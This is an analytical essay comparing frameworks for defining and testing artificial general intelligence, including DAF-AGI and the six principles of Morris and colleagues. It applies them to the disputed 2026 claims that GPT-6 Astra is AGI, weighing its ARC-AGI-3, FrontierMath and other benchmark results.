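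The argument assumes that every agent and task has a finite written description, and that a computer can simulate what happens when an agent attempts a task. It also assumes that whether an agent is an AGI depends only on its behaviour, and that at least one possible agent is an AGI and at least one is not. The examiner program must give the correct answer for every possible agent.

The weakest step in the proof is the use of Rice's theorem, which concerns programs that may run forever. Majumdar's agents have a limited budget, which normally includes time. An examiner could stop an agent when its time ran out and mark the task as failed, without finding out whether the agent would have finished. If the list of tasks were finite, the examiner could in principle test the agent on all of them. The proof doesn't address this difference, so it doesn't establish the result for the agents the axioms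 describe.

Even a valid proof would have limited practical importance. No method can determine for every program whether it will finish, but programmers can prove the answer for many particular programs. Similarly, an examiner might recognise some AGIs with certainty and others with high probability. An AI that designs its successor doesn't need certainty either, since it could improve the design by testing it, as human engineers do.

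### Who writes and certifies the definition

*The Relativity of AGI* leaves open who should choose the tasks. Aguilera Briones's DAF-AGI framework, from a single-author preprint of June 2026, includes authority over a definition in the assessment. The framework builds partly on Carnap's requirements for a good concept and is meant for people, such as regulators, who have to apply a definition written by someone else. They can use it to check whether independent, competent evaluators could settle from the definition whether a system is an AGI.

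Each definition receives a grade of high, partial or low on five criteria. Testability requires a procedure that others could repeat. Generality requires either a broad set of areas fixed in advance or success on tasks for which nobody has prepared the system. Autonomy requires the definition to say whether a system must act autonomously or whether answering prompts is enough. The comparison standard must be exact, for example by saying which humans the system has to match. Stability means that the same rule gives comparable results over time and that nobody can change it retroactively.

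Aguilera Briones sorts definitions into five families and scores one example of each:

| Family | Example scored | Testability | Generality | Autonomy | Comparison standard | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance | A composite of common claims | Partial | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| Economic | OpenAI's charter | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| Levels | "Levels of AGI" | Partial | High | High | Partial | Partial |
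| Psychological tests | Hendrycks and colleagues | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |
| Efficient learning | Chollet and ARC-AGI | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |

A sixth position, that no shared definition is available or even desirable, gets only one grade, a low one for testability. The grades are not added up, because a total would hide the reasons for disagreement.

"Levels of AGI" gets a partial rating for testability because it supplies no benchmark, and a high rating for autonomy because it has a separate scale for it. Its comparison with percentiles of skilled adults needs more detail, and it has no fixed procedure for revising the levels.

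The second part of the framework is an audit of who wrote the definition, who benefits from a particular verdict, who certifies that a system qualifies, who can check or challenge the decision, and who may change the rule. For "Levels of AGI", the audit records that a company developing such systems wrote the definition and has an interest in how they are rated, and that the definition gives nobody else a formal role in certifying the result. None of the six principles deals with such an interest, though Aguilera Briones stresses that it doesn't make a definition wrong.

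The question matters most to countries that import both AI and the standards for judging it. Aguilera Briones cites an index covering nineteen Latin American countries, which together produce about 6.6% of the world's output but receive only 1.12% of global AI investment. Such countries can use a foreign definition, but they need enough expertise to challenge it or reject a later revision.

Aguilera Briones tested the framework on the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many tasks. On evidence from 2024 and 2025, the claim could be established only under the performance family. The result under the economic family was unclear without evidence about how much human labour AI could replace. The claim was not established under the other families. The phrase "a well-educated adult" contributes to the confusion, because outperforming such a person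 at many separate tasks is much easier than matching the person's whole range of abilities.

The grades are open to challenge. The lowest belong to a definition that Aguilera Briones assembled from several sources. No single researcher proposed it in that form, so it is easy to find fault with. Some of the highest grades are too generous. Hendrycks and colleagues get high grades for testability and for their comparison standard, although their framework has neither a fixed set of questions nor a human sample.

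Aguilera Briones acknowledges that nobody else has applied the framework, and that it is unknown whether independent evaluators would give the same grades. Aguilera Briones also discloses that wider use of the framework would benefit their own research programme. The grades also depend on what a definition is for. Some false alarms could be reasonable in a definition meant to trigger safety measures early, but they would be a fault in one meant to settle a contract.

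### The case against using AGI as a goal

In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues ask whether researchers should organise their work around AGI at all. They name six "traps", including the illusion of consensus, and argue that talk of AGI makes each worse.

A vague goal can lead to bad science because researchers may not specify what result would count against their claims. For example, someone might say a model that links objects to their visual context has "imagination" without checking whether this resembles what people mean by the word. Researchers can also easily run an open-ended experiment, find something interesting, and present it as confirmation of a theory about AGI.

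Another trap, the "goal lottery", occurs when luck or money makes a goal popular without enough scientific or social reason. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues give OpenAI's emphasis on economic value as an example. They are also somewhat sceptical of ARC-AGI, because publicity about high scores can encourage people to chase the score for its own sake. A further trap is what they call "generality debt", in which a team that promises a system for every purpose can put off deciding whom it is for and how to tell whether it works, much as a programmer can postpone repairs that later take more work.

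They recommend more specific goals, more varied goals and methods, and a larger role for other disciplines and communities in choosing them. If the field still wants one unifying goal, they suggest that it be to support and benefit human beings.

The best reply draws on Chollet's 2019 argument that clear goals and measures are among the strongest drivers of scientific progress, and that researchers without an explicit definition of intelligence fall back on an implicit one. He gave the field's fascination with beating humans at games as an example. If researchers stopped talking about AGI, companies might pursue much the same goal without stating it, which would make it harder to criticise. "Benefiting human beings" could also create its own illusion of consensus, because people disagree about what benefits them at least as much as they do about intelligence.

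This reply supports using a precise definition more than it supports using the term "AGI". Blili-Hamelin and colleagues can accept that measurable goals help and still prefer many specific ones, such as detecting a particular cancer earlier, to the single goal of AGI.

The weakest step in their own argument is the claim that talk of AGI makes these problems worse. They document weak experiments and misleading benchmarks throughout AI research, including in work unrelated to AGI. They also discuss the decades when the field neglected deep learning while industry invested heavily in expert systems, programs that applied rules written by specialists. This shows that a field can commit too heavily to one approach, but it happened before AGI became a popular goal. Comparing research that aims at AGI with similar research that doesn't would give better evidence.

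### Which criteria the frameworks share

Everyone who proposes criteria wants a testable definition, but they disagree about how much the examiner should reveal. Chollet wants tasks that developers don't know in advance, while Majumdar wants anyone who claims AGI to state the task distribution for that claim. An examiner can satisfy both by publishing the kinds of task and how much each counts, but keeping the individual tasks secret.

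The ability to learn new tasks is also a widely supported criterion. Morris and colleagues treat it as one requirement among several, while Chollet, like Goldfeder and colleagues, makes it central. A system that has excellent skills but can't learn new ones therefore fails under all three approaches. If a system learns quickly but can't yet do much, it would rate highly only under Chollet's approach and that of Goldfeder and colleagues.

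The table leaves out Blili-Hamelin and colleagues because they don't propose a definition. Aguilera Briones's framework is for grading definitions instead of systems, so its entries describe what a definition has to specify.

| Criterion | Morris and colleagues | Chollet | Goldfeder and colleagues | *The Relativity of AGI* | Aguilera Briones |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testable | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, but no infallible test | Yes |
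| Wide range of tasks | Required | Required, within human experience | Rejected as a goal | Required, for a stated distribution | Required |
| Learning new tasks | Required | Central | Central | Required | One of two ways to show generality |
| Comparison with people | Skilled adults | Humans as the reference | Must exceed people, but tests shouldn't centre on them | Rejected as undefined | Optional, but any standard must be exact |
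| Built-in knowledge and training | Not counted | Counted | Only speed of learning counts | Limited by a budget | Not required |
| Autonomy | Separate scale | Not stated | Not stated | Required | Definition must state its position |
| Obeying constraints | Not required | Not required | Not required | Required | Not required |
| Independence of whoever certifies | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Audited separately |

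## The frameworks applied to GPT-6 Astra

On 3 September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, a language model that can operate a computer through the screen, much as a person does. Within days, two technology executives linked it to the arrival of AGI. Astra is a good test case for the frameworks because OpenAI and outside testers have published many of its results, some of them very high.

### The claims and the replies

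Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, ended a press briefing by saying "Welcome to the AGI era", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* also quotes him as saying, "For me personally, I do think we're there". But he left it "up to the reader to decide" whether Astra qualified, as The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026) reports. Before the launch, in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, he called AGI "blurry" and said that the model to cross "most people's AGI threshold" might be Astra, the one before it or the next.

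On 6 September, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wrote on X, "AGI has arrived." The Next Web (2026) points out that he was replying to the head of Crusoe, the company that built OpenAI's data centre campus in Texas, and that his post credited the more than 100,000 Nvidia chips used to train Astra. He had a commercial reason to welcome the milestone.

Neither man named a definition, a test or a standard of evidence, as the AGI Society noted on 10 September. OpenAI has used two definitions, the one in its charter and "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". Rebecca Johnson, who works on AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, criticised both in Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026). She said the charter's definition relies on a judgement about which work is valuable, and the other doesn't specify which humans, or what the system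 must be smarter at. The same article quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, calling AGI an "irrelevant marketing term".

Gary Marcus replied that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions", according to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*. Marcus was more positive about the model, writing in a first reaction that reports suggested "a genuine advance", as quoted by gleem in the forum thread *On Progress Toward AGI*. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales told Information Age he was confident that people would find "trivial things that an eight-year-old can do that Astra fails at".

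Two of the researchers Musser interviewed also reached different conclusions. Ben Goertzel, who had been using Astra, found that it did only what he could do himself, though faster, and that it lacked a creative spark. Blaise Agüera y Arcas thinks AGI arrived with the first large language models, because learning to predict text gave them abilities far beyond language. By his standard, Astra is an AGI but not the first.

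Forrester, a consultancy, accepted that AGI had arrived in a "competent" form and accused independent critics of moving the goalposts. It complained that Marcus had helped write the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues but then turned to the ten tasks in his bet with Miles Brundage, several of which look more like tests of superintelligence. The complaint is reasonable about the hardest tasks, but it doesn't support Huang's claim, because he hadn't shown that Astra met the earlier definition either.

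### The published results

The table lists the main results. The first two come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and the rest are OpenAI's own figures from *GPT-6 Astra*.

| Test | What it covers | Astra's score | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3, standard harness | Learning unfamiliar games without instructions | 62.7% | ARC Prize |
| ARC-AGI-3, provider's harness | The same games | 99.9% | ARC Prize |
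| FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2) | Very hard mathematics | 97.6% | OpenAI |
| OSWorld 2.0, offline tasks | Using a computer | 72.6% | OpenAI |
| Agents' Last Exam | Professional work in several steps | 59.3% | OpenAI |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | Expert questions in many subjects | 57.2% | OpenAI |
| AutomationBench | Professional work | 41.4% | OpenAI |

ARC-AGI-3 is the successor to François Chollet's grid puzzles. The player enters a turn-based game with no instructions and has to explore, work out the goal and the rules, and plan a way to win. The test measures whether the player finishes and how few actions it needs.

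The two ARC-AGI-3 scores come from different harnesses, the software through which the model plays. In the standard harness, Astra carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The provider's harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and compresses long conversations. The choice of harness affected the score more than reasoning effort did. With reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% in the provider's harness, well above its best score in the standard one.

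ARC Prize treats the standard harness as the fair way to compare companies, and believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games with it. There is a good case for using the other harness to compare Astra with people, because a person playing a game remembers what they were thinking a moment ago and doesn't have to rely on written notes. Burnell and colleagues' advice to test the whole system also supports using that harness. The gap between results on the two harnesses still matters, because it shows that Astra's ability to learn a game depends heavily on how the surrounding software handles its memory.

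The other figures also have limits. Epoch AI, an AI research organisation, runs FrontierMath, but Vellum, a software company, points out that OpenAI paid for its development and has exclusive access to part of it. Astra's 72.6% on OSWorld includes partial credit for unfinished tasks, so it isn't the share of tasks that Astra completed. It also covers only tasks that work without internet access. OpenAI reports each model's best score at any level of reasoning effort, so a customer who chooses a cheaper setting may get worse results.

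In OpenAI's own table, three of Anthropic's Claude models beat Astra on Humanity's Last Exam, the best of them scoring 65.0%. The same three also scored higher on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several tests. If good results across many subjects make Astra an AGI, these models could be called AGIs on similar grounds.

### The AGI Society's comparison

The AGI Society assessed Astra against a long list of proposed tests for general intelligence, and separated Astra's results from those of earlier GPT models. It found evidence only from earlier models for Turing's imitation game and for the Lovelace Test, which requires a machine to create something its designers can't explain from the way they built it.

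Results for earlier models may not carry over to Astra. GPT-4.5 passed Jones and Bergen's Turing test, but success depended heavily on style and instructions.

A newer system's achievements don't automatically count for Astra either, because remarkable abilities spread across several models don't show that any one model has them all. Within days of the two claims, OpenAI announced a possible solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations that describe moving fluids. The AGI Society reports that a more capable internal model produced the proof and that Astra only helped to formalise and check it. Outside mathematicians had not yet confirmed the result.

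OpenAI reports that Astra "helped" with a new result about prime numbers. Mathematicians had already shown that infinitely many pairs of primes lie at most 246 apart, and Julia Stadlmann had recently reduced this bound to 240. The result OpenAI reports lowers it to 186. This is better evidence of useful ability than a test score because nobody knew the answer in advance, but it concerns only one field, and it is unclear how much of the work people did.

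### What the six principles admit as evidence

The verdicts from here on are an interpretation of the published evidence, not ratings by the people who proposed the frameworks.

The focus on capabilities rules out several arguments for and against calling Astra an AGI. ARC Prize found that Astra described the games in a compact, code-like notation of its own. Marcus, who has long argued that AI needs symbolic models of the world, felt vindicated. But the notation is a process, so it counts towards AGI only insofar as it helps Astra succeed. By the same principle, Joscha Bach's complaint that today's systems use too much data and computing power doesn't count against Astra. Brockman made a similar argument about memory, telling Stratechery that whether a system stores what it learns in its neural network or in written notes is a detail, as long as it learns and adapts.

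Under the principle about generality and performance, FrontierMath matters much less than Astra's score on it suggests. The score can establish Astra's level on one group of tasks, but an examiner would need results from many more groups to judge its generality.

ARC-AGI-3 is directly relevant to the requirement for metacognitive abilities, since Morris and colleagues count learning new skills as one of them. OpenAI also says that Astra is better than earlier models at asking questions when the answer could change the outcome. That would be evidence of knowing when to ask for help, but OpenAI supports the claim mainly with examples it chose itself.

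The version of Astra on sale refuses requests to write code that exploits a software vulnerability. When OpenAI tested the model without its usual safeguards, it scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of this skill. This result counts under a definition based on potential instead of deployment, because OpenAI's safety policy doesn't change what the underlying model can do.

Astra's scores on Agents' Last Exam (59.3%) and AutomationBench (41.4%) are less impressive than its results on ARC Prize's games, but they are more informative by the standard of ecological validity because the tasks are closer to what people value at work. ARC Prize says its games have fixed rules and clear goals, and don't represent the complexity of the real world.

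The last principle is to define a path to AGI rather than a single endpoint. Brockman's position is compatible with this. He told Stratechery that OpenAI once expected a moment when everyone would agree that AGI had arrived, and that this hadn't happened. But he didn't assign Astra a level on that path, so the phrase "AGI era" lacks the measure of progress that the principle was meant to provide.

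### Its place among the levels

To give Astra a level, an examiner needs to know what percentage of skilled adults it performs at least as well as on each of a wide range of tasks. The published percentages don't show this, because OpenAI's table compares Astra with other models and includes no human scores. Astra's 41.4% on AutomationBench would be above the Competent threshold if the median professional scored 30%, but far below it if the median professional scored 90%.

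To compare Astra with people, ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and recorded the median number of actions among those who completed each level of each game. In the provider's harness, Astra needed fewer actions than the median on 96% of the levels, and about half as many on average. This doesn't show that Astra beat 96% of people, because a system slightly better than the median player on nearly every level would get the same figure. The baseline is fairly demanding in one respect, since it leaves out players who failed to finish. But ARC Prize didn't select people for their skill at puzzles, so the baseline doesn't represent the skilled adults that the AGI levels refer to.

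Astra is at least an Emerging AGI, because Morris and colleagues gave that rating to the much weaker chatbots of 2023. It probably reaches the Competent level or higher on many separate tasks, including mathematics and programming. Forrester may therefore be right that it is a Competent AGI, but the evidence doesn't establish this, because nobody has published its percentiles on an agreed list of tasks.

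On the strictest reading of Morris and colleagues, one trivial failure of the kind Walsh predicts would keep Astra out of the Competent level. If "most tasks" allows some exceptions, critics would have to find many such failures to keep it out.

### The ten faculties

The table matches each of Burnell and colleagues' ten faculties with the closest published result for Astra.

| Faculty | Closest result | What it leaves out |
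|---|---|---|
| Perception | 92.7% on finding items on a screen (ScreenSpot-Pro) | Sound and moving images |
| Generation | 95.9% on computer-aided design (BenchCAD) | Speech and most kinds of writing |
| Attention | No test aimed at it | Ignoring distractions |
| Learning | ARC-AGI-3 | Keeping a skill after the game ends |
| Memory | 96.3% on retrieving details from very long texts (MRCR) | Remembering over weeks or months |
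| Reasoning | 95.0% on ARC-AGI-2 | Reasoning outside grid puzzles |
| Metacognition | 4.2% on OpenAI's hallucination test, where lower is better | Whether it declines to answer when unsure |
| Executive functions | ARC-AGI-3 | Plans lasting days, with interruptions |
| Problem solving | 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4 | Problems without a definite answer |
| Social cognition | No test aimed at it | Understanding what people know, want and feel |

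The tests provide some evidence on eight faculties, but they don't amount to a cognitive profile. Developers and other organisations designed them for their own purposes, and several measure more than one faculty. ARC-AGI-3, for example, combines exploration, learning and planning, so a low score wouldn't show which had failed. Only ARC-AGI-3 compares Astra with a sample of the public, and it reports performance against a median instead of the share of people Astra outperforms.

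Social cognition is the most serious gap. GPT-6 Astra's ability to tell that a customer is confused or a colleague is offended is untested, and high scores in mathematics can't make up for that.

The scoring system of Hendrycks and colleagues has the same problem, since they published totals only for earlier models. Long-term memory storage, where GPT-5 scored zero, would be the most useful thing to check.

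OpenAI has tried to improve Astra's memory by letting it keep notes during a long project in Codex, its programming tool, and search earlier parts of the work. That could help Astra remember why a repair failed when it tries again a few days later. Before giving it credit for memory, an examiner would need to test whether it can still use a correction weeks later, in a different project.

In April, Demis Hassabis named continual learning, memory and reasoning as unsolved problems, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*. In October, a month after Astra's release, he still expected AGI in 2028 or 2029. He runs a competitor, but his forecast fits his demanding definition of AGI.

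### Economically valuable work

If the definition in OpenAI's charter includes physical work, the published tests leave out part of what it covers, such as the manual work of nurses, builders and cooks. Astra could still qualify if desk work made up more than half of all economically valuable work and Astra did nearly all of that desk work better than people, but nobody has shown that both conditions hold.

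The claim is more plausible if the definition is restricted to desk work, but it is still not established. The launch results show improved computer use, which could matter a great deal in offices. Astra can work in software that has no special connection for AI, and OpenAI says it can lay out a circuit board or fill in a draft tax return. Axios cautions that it is not yet clear how well Astra handles such tasks in the real world without critical errors.

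The results tables for GPT-6 Astra's September launch contain no score on GDPval, OpenAI's test of work from many occupations. In November, OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, which scored 6.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on an in-house version of the test, according to Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026). The difference shows that GPT-6 Astra had room to improve, but it doesn't show how either model compares with professionals, which is the comparison the charter's definition requires.

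Even with good data, the verdict would depend on what "outperform" means. Goertzel's experience of Astra, for example, counts in its favour only if the word includes speed. Testing the charter-based claim requires a fixed, weighted list of occupations, a comparison with the people who do those jobs, and a decision about what counts as better.

The successor also makes it harder to treat the September claim as marking a historic threshold. On the Artificial Analysis index that Mynavi News cites, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 62, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 65. GPT-6.2 Sol, a cheaper model for everyday work, scored 57, about the same as the original Astra. Anyone who called the original an AGI because of its general level of ability would have had to call several models AGIs by November.

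### Learning new skills efficiently

The strongest case for calling Astra AGI uses Chollet's definition of intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills. ARC Prize had expected AI to need many more actions than people to learn a game, even when it succeeded, but Astra needed fewer than people did. ARC Prize concludes that Astra has surpassed human parity by this measure, and that leading models generally play about as efficiently as people once they understand how a game works.

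ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The result is evidence that GPT-6 Astra learns one kind of game as efficiently as a human, but it is little evidence that the model can acquire every skill a human can.

Chollet's definition also accounts for built-in knowledge and earlier practice, but the number of actions in a game measures only experience with that game. To adjust for earlier practice, an examiner would need to know what Astra had practised during training. Brockman told Stratechery that OpenAI wasn't discussing the model's internal details or architecture, except to say that the training run had used more than 100,000 chips.

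Tools complicate the comparison further. In a third harness, PRO-LONG, Astra could run its own code, and it wrote a maze solver, a planner and programs that tracked moving guards. Building such tools is a useful skill, but the people in ARC Prize's sample had no code interpreter or scratch pad, so ARC Prize treats the PRO-LONG results as the joint performance of the model and its tools.

On this evidence, Astra learns one family of unfamiliar games at least as efficiently as typical successful players, if it can keep its reasoning between turns. To assess general intelligence, an examiner could give Astra and a group of people several unrelated things to learn, such as a new filing system, a card game and the preferences of a difficult client. The examiner would then have to measure how much practice each learner needed and test them all again a month later.
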